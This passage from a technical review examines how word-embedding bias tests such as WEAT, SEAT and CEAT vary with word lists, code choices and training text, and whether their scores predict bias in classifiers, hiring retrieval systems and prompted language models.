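If the ten pairs' scores correlate at about 0.5, as the angle between the pairs suggests, eight pairs together would have an alpha of 0.89. Results from single pairs therefore exaggerate how much the standard tests depend on word choice, since those tests have at least seven words in each attribute list.

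Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, calculated alpha for 23 gender pairs and for six of WEAT's word lists, including mathematics, arts and career. Most values were above 0.7, a level psychologists usually accept. However, 23 pairs reach 0.72 even if their scores correlate at only 0.1, so a long list can have an acceptable alpha despite the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. The results also depended on the text. The mathematics words had consistent scores in vectors trained on a science forum, but in vectors trained on a history forum their consistency was low and varied a lot with the method.

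Du and colleagues also trained each set of vectors 32 times, changing only the random starting numbers. Most words' scores were reasonably stable from run to run. About one word in 1,000 in the full vocabulary had a very unstable score, ten times the rate among the 10,000 most common words. Chance in training is therefore a minor problem for common words in a large collection, but a bigger one for rare words, as in Müller and colleagues' experiment with news text.

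Lastly, Zhang and colleagues compared three scoring rules: the difference of cosines, Ethayarajh and colleagues' β, and a count of how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. They concluded that the rules generally fail to agree, but the low agreement concerns a narrow question, such as which gender pairs make a given word look more male. Across words, the three rules' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, so they would put occupations in a similar order. The first two rules nearly always gave the same direction when they used the same gender pair, so the choice of words mattered more than the choice between those two formulas.

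### What averaging hides

WEAT's p-value doesn't include this uncertainty about the attribute words. In the flowers and insects example, "rose" had an average similarity of 0.28 to the pleasant words and 0.18 to the unpleasant ones, so its *s* was 0.10. Four pleasant words with similarities of 0.28 each would give that average, but so would four with similarities of 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. In the second case, dropping the word with a similarity of 0.70 lowers the average to 0.14 and *s* to −0.04. WEAT doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because it uses only the average and its permutation test never changes the attribute words.

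In *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024, first circulated in 2023) argue that averaging in this way "manufactures" false confidence. They simulated two groups of eight target words with no real difference between them by drawing every similarity at random from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.08. They picked out one unusual sample with a *d* of 1.27 and a p-value of 0.0086, and report that about 38% of such random samples have a *d* at least that extreme.

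That figure can't be right. The 16 *s* values in their simulation are independent draws from one distribution, which is the case that the permutation test handles correctly, so a *d* of 1.27 or more in either direction should occur in less than 1% of samples. Their plot's scale also runs to 5, although *d* can't exceed 2, so the simulation probably calculated something else. The permutation test is sound for testing whether these particular target words differ on these particular attribute words. Their objection is valid for the broader question that most readers care about, which is whether the result would hold with a new list of words for "pleasant".

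### The Bayesian reanalysis

Their alternative keeps every pair of words separate. It uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and sorts attribute words into four types. A word can belong to the stereotype of the target's own group, to the stereotype of another group, to a list of ordinary words about people or to a list of neutral words. In outline, the distance between a target word *t* and an attribute word *a* of type *k* follows

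$$\text{distance}(t,a)\sim\text{Normal}(m_{t,k},\,\sigma),\qquad m_{t,k}\sim\text{Normal}(\bar m_k,\,\sigma_k)$$

Each target word has its own average distance to each type of word, and these averages vary around an overall average for the type. The model starts from a loose assumption that the overall averages are near 1, the distance between unrelated words, and updates it from the data. This gives a range of plausible values for every average, for single words such as "priest" and for the whole list. If the text contains the stereotype, a group's own stereotype words should be clearly closer to the group than the other three types are.

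An earlier study of religious stereotypes in Reddit text treated an average similarity of about 0.14 as a sign of bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that 44% of the similarities between religious terms and neutral words were at least that far from zero.

Most of the associations they re-examined became small or uncertain:

- For flowers and insects, the matching words were somewhat closer, but only slightly closer than neutral words.
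- For mathematics and arts in Reddit vectors, they found no reason to think that the distances differed systematically.
- For religion, and for race in the Google News and GloVe vectors, a group's own stereotype words were no closer than those of other groups.
- For gender in Reddit vectors, both sets of stereotype words were much closer to gendered terms than the control words were (distances of about 0.6 against 0.9), but men's and women's stereotypes were about equally close to either gender.

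Single words sometimes gave different results from the list as a whole. The words closest to "muslim" tended to come from the stereotype about Muslims, while those closest to "priest" were ordinary words about people. After a procedure meant to remove religious bias, the average distance rose from 0.859 to 0.934, closer to 1, but the pattern for "muslim" stayed the same.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that with lists this short there is usually no strong reason to claim systematic bias. This does not show that there is no bias, because a real but modest association would also produce wide ranges. They compared the types by checking whether the ranges overlap, a method they admit is crude and that can miss real differences. Their model also has no term for attribute words that are close to everything. WEAT cancels the effect of these words by subtraction, but in this model they add to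 the variation and can widen the ranges.

The small differences are expected, because the difference between matching and mismatching distances is half of WEAT's gap. Wolfe and colleagues' gap of 0.09 for flowers and insects therefore corresponds to a difference of only 0.045 here. However, the reanalysis covers only two of the ten standard tests, the one on flowers and insects and the one on mathematics and arts. It leaves the best-known results untested, including those from tests with people's names.

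### Drawing the words at random

Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, choose the attribute words at random. Their method, SD-WEAT, pools the two attribute lists, draws four words, splits them into two pairs and calculates *d*. It repeats this 100 times, and the score is the standard deviation of the results. The idea is that if the target groups differ strongly on these words, *d* will vary widely between positive and negative as the words change sides.

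On the ten standard tests with GloVe vectors, the new scores correlated with the ordinary ones at 0.79. They also varied less than the ordinary scores when the team trained the same kind of model nine times. Some of that stability arises because each new score summarises 100 draws and the new scores are smaller.

A standard deviation has no direction, so the score can't show which group is closer to the pleasant words. The score also isn't zero when there is no bias, because *d* varies even with random attribute words. Gray and colleagues therefore compare each score with scores from random dictionary words. By that standard, eight of the ten GloVe results were significant, but *d* varied less for mathematics and arts than it would for random words (*p* > 0.99). With three BERT-type models, only two of 30 results were significant.

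### From words to sentences

Models such as BERT give a word a different vector in every sentence, so a tester has to supply the sentences. May and colleagues' Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT, 2019) inserts each word into simple templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here", then runs WEAT on the sentence vectors. The templates contain as little meaning as possible, so differences between the vectors should come from the inserted words.

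The templates still affect the score, *d*. One of the seven models tested averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence, so "Katie" contributes the same vector to every sentence. Yet on the test with 64 European American and African American names, *d* fell from 1.41 for single words to 0.52 for sentences. The drop can only come from the templates, probably because they make sentences about the same group differ from one another, which increases the standard deviation that *d* is divided by.

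P-values tended to move the other way, and more of the sentence tests were significant. Each name appears in several sentences, and the permutation test counts every sentence as separate evidence. But putting eight names into five templates doesn't add any names, so these p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Some results also contradicted each other. The mathematics and arts test should give results similar to those of the science and arts test, but their p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14, respectively, with BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 with the first GPT model. May and colleagues suspected that, for these models, the lists did not form coherent concepts or cosine similarity was the wrong measure, which fits the later evidence on crowded vectors.

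*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) kept the templates but used only the inserted word's vector, to reduce interference from the rest of the sentence. In 2021, Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan replaced the templates with real sentences in the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). According to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), a program finds Reddit comments that contain each test word, picks one comment per word at random and calculates *d* from the words' vectors in those comments. By default it does this 10,000 times. The final score is a weighted average of the results, and their spread shows how much the association depends on context.

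### Small choices in the code

Husse and Spitz (2022) reran these methods in *Mind Your Bias* to find out why earlier results conflicted. They used eight tests and five models: ELMo (the earliest), BERT, GPT-2, and OPT and BLOOM, which were both new that year.

One cause was a programming error in the original SEAT code, which took ELMo's vectors for characters instead of whole words. Tan and Celis built on that code, so their ELMo results were wrong too. May and colleagues had noticed that ELMo's results for the race tests became weaker as the word lists grew longer, and had read this as a sign that the model represents similar words very differently. The error is a simpler explanation, but it can't explain the contradictory results for BERT and GPT.

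CEAT scores changed much less. For flowers and insects in ELMo, Husse and Spitz got 1.32, compared with the original score of 1.35. But in GPT-2, the scores of two tests about African American women changed sign, which Husse and Spitz attribute to their use of full phrases, such as "fried chicken" where the original study used only "chicken".

They then varied one choice at a time. Vectors for whole sentences gave smaller scores than vectors for single words, and the scores were significant less often. Templates gave larger scores on average than Reddit comments, but the comments gave significant results more often. Names worked better than group terms for race, while for gender the two worked about equally well. When a model split a long word into pieces, the way they combined the pieces made no noticeable difference.

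Statistical significance means little in CEAT. Every test was significant except the gender tests on BLOOM, and in that model a score of 0.08 for flowers and insects was enough. Sampling ten thousand sets of sentences makes the average for the chosen words very precise, but it adds no new words. The sentences also come from one website in 2014, whose users were mostly young American men, and names such as Tanisha are rare there.

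Husse and Spitz found the field "both worse than previously acknowledged" and better than expected, because correcting the errors brought the published results into closer agreement. All five models are now old, but anyone who tests a current model still has to make the same kinds of choice, and anyone who tests with prompts also has to choose their wording.

### Which documents drive a score

A score can also depend heavily on a small part of the text. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, defined a document's contribution as the change in the score when someone removes it:

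$$\Delta_k=d(\text{all documents})-d(\text{all documents except }k)$$

The obvious way to calculate this is to delete the document and train the vectors again, but nobody can do that for every article in a newspaper archive. Brunet and colleagues found a shortcut for GloVe. Each document adds its own counts to GloVe's table of word pairs, so removing the document just means subtracting them. The shortcut then estimates how far each test word's vector would move:

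$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-\frac{1}{V}H_i^{-1}\big[\nabla L(\tilde X_i)-\nabla L(X_i)\big]$$

Here $w_i$ is the word's current vector, *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary, and $X_i$ and $\tilde X_i$ are the word's counts before and after the removal. The bracket measures how much the removal changes the pull on the vector, and $H_i$ measures how firmly the remaining text holds the vector in place. A rare word appears in little text, so removing one article can move its vector a long way.

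The calculation is fast because WEAT uses only a few dozen words and most articles contain few of them. It assumes that the rest of the model stays fixed, which is reasonable only when the removed part is small. The team checked the predictions by removing sets of documents and retraining the model. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) describes the agreement between the predictions and the retrained results as remarkable.

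Brunet and colleagues applied the method to a simplified Wikipedia and to *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They removed the 10,000 *Times* articles, out of more than a million, that contributed most to the GloVe score, and trained word2vec vectors on the rest. The word2vec score fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Since they had chosen the articles using GloVe, the effect can't be specific to one training method.

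Removing 10,000 random articles would not necessarily change the score as much. Removing the most extreme cases changes almost any average, and here each article contributed only about 0.0001. Still, a score near zero is weak evidence about a collection if someone had a reason to lower it. A company could pass the test by deleting a small, well-chosen part of its training text and leaving nearly everything else unchanged.

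A high score for a whole collection could also come from a minority of its writers. *POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each author a vector. The method adds an artificial word for the author to the start of each of that person's posts, trains a BERT model a little further, and compares the artificial word's vector with two attribute lists. A researcher can then see whether most authors share an association or a few account for it. Authors with few posts will probably have unreliable vectors, for the same reason that rare names do.

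### What a careful tester should report

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) notes that there is no standard for the evidence needed to trust a bias measure. At a minimum, a tester should report the complete word lists, with the source of each list and the reason for using it. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list for one published study, and for several others they could not tell which lists belonged to which experiment. A tester should also report which words were missing from the vocabulary and how often the others occur.

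A tester needs to recalculate the score with at least one other published word list for the same concept, chosen before seeing the results. If the two lists give different scores, the range between them is more informative than either score alone. Similarities measured for neutral words show how large a similarity has to be to be meaningful. To estimate a margin of error, a tester can recalculate the score a few thousand times, each time randomly redrawing the words in each of the four lists with repeats allowed. Unlike the permutation test, this method treats the attribute words as a sample.

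Someone who trains the vectors can also resample the documents and train again, as Antoniak and Mimno did 20 times for each collection. The variation in the results then reflects both chance in training and dependence on a few articles. This is usually impossible with ready-made vectors, so the margin of error reflects only the choice of words. For a model whose vectors depend on context, the report should include the sentences, the exact vector taken from the model and the code. Husse and Spitz could not have traced the ELMo error without them.

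A tester should report every test, including those with no significant result. Tan and Celis ran 92 tests, and at the usual 0.05 threshold, about four or five of them would be significant by chance even if the model had no associations.

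## Do embedding scores predict the bias of classifiers built on them?

An embedding's score describes only its vectors, even when other testers can reproduce it. A company that builds a classifier on those vectors needs to know whether a high score means a large gap between groups in the classifier's decisions, and whether lowering the score would shrink that gap. One way to find out is to train the same kind of classifier on many embeddings with different scores and compare the classifiers' decisions.

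### Hundreds of models with adjusted bias

Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and four colleagues did this on a large scale in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They needed embeddings with a wide range of bias, so they altered them in two ways. First, they edited the training text, deleting some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to weaken the association, or some that go against it to strengthen it. Second, they used Attract-Repel, a program that adjusts finished vectors by pulling chosen pairs of words together and pushing others apart. To weaken the stereotype, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst".

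The team then trained systems for two tasks, keeping the word vectors fixed during training. The tasks were coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They used word2vec and fastText, a method that builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. Altogether they compared hundreds of trained models.

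For coreference, the team measured the decision gap with WinoBias, a test set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she". The gap is how much better a system does on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that go against it. For hate speech, the team compared recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) between groups of targets, such as men and women. The English association scores came from the WEAT tests on careers, mathematics and science, with words like "man" and "woman" in place of first names.

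No relationship held across all the conditions. For English coreference, higher WEAT scores went with larger gaps in word2vec, a correlation Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call moderate, but there was no significant correlation in fastText. For English hate speech, the overall results showed no relationship either, but the gap in recall rose with the score when the team had moved the finished vectors and fell when they had edited the text. The same score could therefore go with different gaps, depending on how the team had changed the embedding.

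Even without alterations, the choice of embedding method could reverse a gap in precision. Detectors that used fastText were 10 points more precise for hate speech aimed at men than for that aimed at women, while those that used word2vec were 4 points less precise for hate speech aimed at men.

The Spanish tests needed new word lists because words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. In an earlier translation of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for science and art were feminine, including *ciencia*, *geometría*, *escultura* and *novela*. The team balanced the lists with masculine and feminine forms of the same words, such as *científico* and *científica*. They still found no positive overall correlation for gender or for migrants, although they had fewer Spanish embeddings to compare.

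They concluded that developers should not use WEAT to judge whether they have made a system fairer. The paper's title slightly overstates its results, since the word2vec coreference systems did show a link between WEAT scores and system bias. That exception is informative because WinoBias and the career test both involve work.

### Matching the stereotypes

A test of whether text links men with mathematics may not predict whether a system links "he" with "physician". Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, therefore repeated the English experiments with words taken from the test data. For WinoBias, the target words were its stereotypically male and female jobs, and the attribute words were "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used pointwise mutual information to find words typical of hateful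 tweets, harmless tweets and each group, then chose the final words by hand. They also compared tweets in African American English with tweets in white-sounding English.

They made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT scores and gaps in precision, recall and F1, which combines the two:

| Decision gap | Words from the test data | Standard WEAT lists |
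|---|---|---|
| Coreference, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| Coreference, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, the correlation went from none to very strong, but the scoring words and the embeddings both changed. Katô and Miyao used the WinoBias words to alter the embeddings as well as to score them, whereas the embeddings in the right-hand column were altered using words for careers, families, school subjects and the arts. Those alterations may have had little effect on the job words in WinoBias, which would leave hardly any relevant variation for the standard scores to predict. Scoring the same 45 embeddings with both sets of word lists would have separated the effect of the scoring words from that of the embeddings.

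A correlation of 0.9 also doesn't mean that a system is unbiased when its embeddings have a WEAT score of zero. Katô and Miyao found that the F1 gap on WinoBias was still about 0.1 at that score. The coreference system learns from its own training text too, and that text can contain the same stereotypes about jobs.

The hate speech results are weak, but they show a pattern. If the vectors link African American English with hateful words, a detector should flag more tweets written in it. It would then catch more of the hateful ones, raising recall for that group, but also flag more harmless ones, lowering precision. The same reasoning gives predictions for gender. With words from the test data, all eight correlations for precision and recall had the predicted sign. These correlations are not independent, because precision and recall usually trade off against each other within one detector,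 and only one was statistically significant (0.33, *p* = 0.021). Still, the association may have a small effect that 45 embeddings are too few to measure.

Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference resolution resembles WEAT more closely than hate speech detection does. A coreference system has to connect a pronoun with a job, and WEAT measures how close those same words are. A hate speech detector has to judge a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

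### Language models that receive further training

Developers usually build newer classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning changes the vectors, so a score measured beforehand may no longer describe the model that makes the decisions.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared scores with outcomes across 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Two outcomes were how often classifiers of toxic or hateful text wrongly flagged harmless text that mentioned a given group. The other two were ratings of the toxicity and sentiment of text the models wrote to continue sentences from Wikipedia. For every measure, the researchers calculated how much the results varied between groups, then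 correlated those variances across the models.

One of their association scores was CEAT, the version of WEAT for words in real sentences, which normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words. They also ran it with toxic and non-toxic words picked from the data of one of the classification tasks. Each cell below gives the correlation with the original words, then with the new ones:

| Outcome | Gender | Race | Religion |
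|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier (Jigsaw data) | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Hate speech classifier (HateXplain data) | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Matching the words raised eight of the nine correlations with toxicity and hate speech outcomes and left the other unchanged. The correlations with sentiment fell for gender and race, as they should when the score no longer measures sentiment. But the correlations for classifiers remain modest, and only one of the six exceeds about 0.46, the threshold for statistical significance with 19 models. The 0.91 correlation is for generated text and is based on 12 models, because the others were unsuitable for generating text.

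The use of variances is another reason for caution, because a variance doesn't show which groups score high or low. Suppose a model links group A with toxic words most strongly and group C least, but its classifier wrongly flags texts about C most often and texts about A least. Both variances could be high, and the model would count as evidence that the score predicts the errors, although it predicts them for the wrong group.

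Cao and colleagues also used a score based on how much naming a group raises the probability that particular words fill a blank. For race, this score correlated at 0.73 with the HateXplain outcome and at −0.37 with the Jigsaw outcome. Both outcomes are rates of false alarms about harmless text, so a developer who checked the score on only one data set could have been wrong about the direction of the correlation on the other.

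For occupations, the evidence comes from fewer models. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, fine-tuned five BERT-type models on the biographies dataset and compared each model's true positive rate gap with several association scores. Tan and Celis's version of WEAT, which uses the vector of the inserted word, correlated strongly with the gap, while the other scores correlated less strongly. With only five models, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant.

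Most of the correlations with the biographies measure were also negative. Delobelle and colleagues call this expected because that measure rises with bias. This follows only if the association scores fall as bias rises, but WEAT-type scores normally rise. If these scores did too, the models with stronger stereotypes tended to have smaller gaps.

Their other experiments point to a simpler reason for weak correlations, which is that the scores are noisy. They scored many random sets of professions using different sentence templates. "There is the …" and "The … is there" contain the same words, yet with vectors for whole sentences, the two templates' scores had a slightly negative correlation. A measure that barely agrees with itself can't agree well with anything else. In general,

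$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{score}}\,\rho_{\text{gap}}}$$

where the two ρ values are the reliabilities of the score and of the gap, meaning the correlation between two equally good measurements of the same thing. If the score has a reliability of 0.4 and the gap 0.9, even a perfect relationship will show up as a correlation of only 0.6. Some of the published null results may therefore reflect bad measurements of a real link. That is little comfort to a developer, who has only the bad measurements to go on.

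### When similarity is the decision

The strongest evidence that bias carries over comes from models that handle both images and text. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied three models that place pictures and phrases in the same vector space. They compared association scores for six social groups with what the models retrieved when matching images to text. The correlation averaged 0.83 over 114 analyses and was higher in larger and better-performing models.

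These models received no further training for the retrieval task. They ranked pictures by how similar each picture's vector was to the text's vector, and the association scores measured similarity in the same space, so we would expect a high correlation. The study is good evidence about search systems that work this way, and it is consistent with the coreference results, but it doesn't show that association scores predict the decisions of a classifier that learns its own rules from labelled examples.

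### Changing the vectors and watching the decisions

Models that differ in their scores usually also differ in size and training text, so a correlation between models can't establish that the associations cause the gap. A stronger test is to alter the associations and see how the decisions change. The coreference experiments with altered embeddings come close to this, and in them the gap changed with the association.

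Altering an embedding can fail because it changes the bias score and little else. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods meant to remove gender bias from embeddings, one of them from Bolukbasi and colleagues. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with each gender in the original vectors and used k-means to sort all 1,000 into two clusters. The clusters matched the original gender association of 99.9% of the words before Bolukbasi and colleagues' treatment and 92.5% after it. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still grouped with other words that used to be closer to "she".

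George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, explain how such links arise. In their example, two thirds of the engineers in a text are men, and writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. If half of the engineers were women, the word would describe engineers only

$$\frac{\tfrac12\times3+\tfrac12\times1}{\tfrac23\times3+\tfrac13\times1}=\frac67$$

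as often. "Handsome" and "engineer" therefore occur together about 17% more often than they would with equal numbers of men and women. Part of this extra link comes from sentences with no "he" or "she" in them, so balancing the pronouns does not remove it. A classifier could use such links to recover gender, much as programs could still predict the subject's gender from biographies without names and pronouns. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided methods like Bolukbasi and colleagues' for this reason, and checked that their own alterations moved whole clusters of words.

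In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reduced a pretrained language model's bias before fine-tuning it to classify occupations or toxic comments, then measured the gaps between groups in the classifiers' decisions. The reduction made little difference to the gaps, which were better explained by biases in the fine-tuning data. But when the model was pretrained, simple changes to how often groups and labels occurred together in that data didn't help either, so pretraining still affected the gaps in some way that the association scores had not captured.

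This result is compatible with the coreference result. The coreference systems had to use the altered vectors unchanged, and the alterations targeted the words in the test. Fine-tuning lets a model change its vectors and relearn removed associations from the task's examples. Steed and colleagues' experiment is closer to the situation of a company that fine-tunes a model, and it gives little reason to expect that removing bias from the pretrained model will be enough.

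### Why the link weakens

A simple classifier shows how task data can override an embedding. It multiplies each number in a text's vector *v* by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. If changing "he" to "she" moves the vector by δ, the total becomes

$$w\cdot(v+\delta)=w\cdot v+w\cdot\delta$$

Suppose the vectors have two numbers and the change moves the first by 0.5, so δ = (0.5, 0). With weights of (2, 0.1), the total changes by 1.0. With weights of (0.1, 2), it changes by only 0.05, although the embedding and its WEAT score are the same. The weights are learned from the labelled examples, so the numbers that encode gender will tend to get more weight if past decisions depended on gender than if they didn't.

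Other evidence can also outweigh the group signal. Suppose the classifier with the larger change of 1.0 labels a biography "surgeon" when its total is above zero. A biography full of operations and hospitals might score 3.0, so a drop of 1.0 wouldn't change its label. A vague biography that scores 0.4 would fall below zero and lose the label. The association changes decisions only in borderline cases, and its score doesn't measure how many of those there are.

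Association tests also contain a purer group signal than most real text, because every sentence in a typical test names a group, while many of the texts a classifier receives do not. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyzed how this affects a linear probe, a simple classifier used to predict a group from a model's vectors. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

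In their experiments on six models and four group distinctions (gender, race, religion and age), the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases when every sentence named a group. When only 30% of the sentences did, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. If the groups are easy to tell apart whenever a text names one, the highest possible AUC for a share α of marked texts is approximately

$$\text{AUC}_{\max}=\tfrac12+\frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)}{2}$$

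With α = 0.3 this gives 0.755. In a pair of texts, the chance that neither names a group is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probe then orders the pair correctly only half the time. It orders the other 51% of pairs correctly, so the total is 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. More complicated probes can't exceed this limit, because the missing information isn't in the text.

The same theory gives a minimum share of marked texts below which an audit is likely to miss the signal. For *n* texts and easily separated groups, it is about

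$$\alpha^*\approx\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

For 300 texts, the predicted share of marked texts is 5.5%, and even the best possible probe would detect the signal only about half the time at that share. In simulations, probes that had to learn from the data needed two to two and a half times the predicted share. If an audit uses fewer marked texts than this and finds nothing, the result is too weak to count as evidence that the model is unbiased.

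Hai and Li offer the difference in purity as one reason why association scores predict real outcomes poorly, but it can explain only part of the problem. If a classifier's decisions differ by 10 points for texts that reveal a group, and 30% of texts do, the average gap is 3 points. This dilution shrinks every model's gap by the same factor, so it doesn't change the correlation with the scores, except that smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from noise. The AUCs are a separate problem. They were perfect in every case, even though the underlying separation between groups varied about fivefold, from 8 to 40, so they can't predict which case will have the largest decision gap.

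A stereotype can affect how a model represents a nurse or a carpenter even when the text doesn't reveal the person's gender. Hai and Li trained a gender probe on the gender-marked sentences, then applied it to sentences about people in various occupations that didn't mention gender. The probe separated mostly male from mostly female occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. Their experiments measured only representations, so the link with actual harm remains open.

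### Embedding models in hiring

Some hiring software ranks résumés directly from embeddings, without a trained classifier. It turns a job description and the résumés into vectors, then ranks the résumés by their cosine similarity to the job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested this method in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They used three embedding models built from large language models, and more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave the résumés names typical of Black or White men or women and compared which ones the models ranked highest.

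The models significantly favoured White names in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. They favoured men's names in 52% and women's names in 11%. These percentages count tests with a statistically significant difference and don't measure its size, so they do not mean that a White applicant has an 85% chance of beating an equally qualified Black applicant. The study didn't involve employers, so it can't show how many people would have lost an interview.

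An audit from October 2026 illustrates how much harder it is to draw conclusions from the vectors alone. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) examined six models of the kind that job recommendation systems use, partly to find out whether the fine-tuning method affects gender bias. Some of the models had been trained to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of texts, and others had been trained by distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's output.

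For each profession in the biographies dataset, Yadav averaged the cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's, and treated a lower average as more bias. The original model scored 0.776, the version trained on relevant pairs 0.764 and the distilled version 0.599. A first analysis treated as many as 290 million pairs of biographies as independent evidence, which made a difference of 0.0046 between two models appear overwhelmingly significant (*p* ≈ 0). Yadav replaced it with a comparison across the 28 professions, in which the distilled model's drop was still highly significant.

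But the measure has no baseline. If distillation spreads all biographies further apart, the similarity between men's and women's biographies falls even if gender plays no part. Comparing that similarity with the similarity between two men's or two women's biographies would reveal this effect. When Yadav re-centred the vectors, or removed the directions in which they varied most, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed, as we would expect if much of it came from the geometry of the vectors.

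The audit therefore relies on a second test, which checks whether a sentence is more similar to a stereotypical ending than to one that goes against the stereotype. After distillation, the preference for the stereotype rose from 0.002 to 0.013 for professions and from −0.002 to 0.013 for gender. For race it fell from 0.009 to about zero. Yadav ran 24 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so about one would probably be significant by chance. At most, this is evidence that, in one model, distillation strengthened some stereotypes and weakened another.

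Yadav acknowledges that the audit did not measure rankings, so nobody knows whether the distilled model would show recruiters fewer women. Researchers could find out without an association score by giving identical résumés men's and women's names, as Wilson and Caliskan did.

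## Does a language model's association change its decisions?

Most people use language models through prompts, which are written instructions that the model answers in text. The companies behind the best-known models don't publish the vectors inside them, so outsiders can't run WEAT on those vectors. But researchers can use prompts to measure both word associations and decisions in the same model.

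### An association test in a prompt

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, introduced the LLM Word Association Test ("LLM" stands for "large language model"). The prompt contains two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words. Half of the words fit one side of a stereotype ("wedding") and half fit the other ("office"). The model has to write one of the two names after each word. The score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

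$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{family words given to Julia}}{\text{all family words}}+\frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all office words}}-1$$

It is 1 if every word follows the stereotype, 0 if the words are evenly split and −1 if every word goes against the stereotype. In one reply about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of the seven humanities and "boy" after five of the seven sciences, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. (The printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, but the worked example in the article divides by the length of each list. The two versions agree here because each name received seven words.)

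Like WEAT's *d*, the score measures how consistent an association is, not how strong it is. A model that always writes its most likely answer would score 1 whether it gave "Ben" a probability of 51% or 99% for each office word. The prompt also doesn't let the model answer that neither name fits.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found consistent associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests, which use more direct questions about groups. The strongest racial associations were with the word "black". Associations with African names were weaker, and there were none with Asian or Hispanic names. "Black" also has negative meanings unrelated to people, which may account for part of the racial score.

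Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, measure associations without a forced choice. They build a network from the words a model produces in response to cue words. They then simulate priming, in which activating one word also activates the words linked to it, and measure how much activation reaches a stereotyped word. People can do the same free-association task, so models and humans can be compared directly. The method does not measure decisions.

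### Lower scores in models that reason

Apsel and Jones (*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, February 2026) repeated the Word Association Test on models from late 2024 and 2025. They used the 15 stereotypes that had given consistent results and ran each test 50 times, with and without "reasoning", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

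| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

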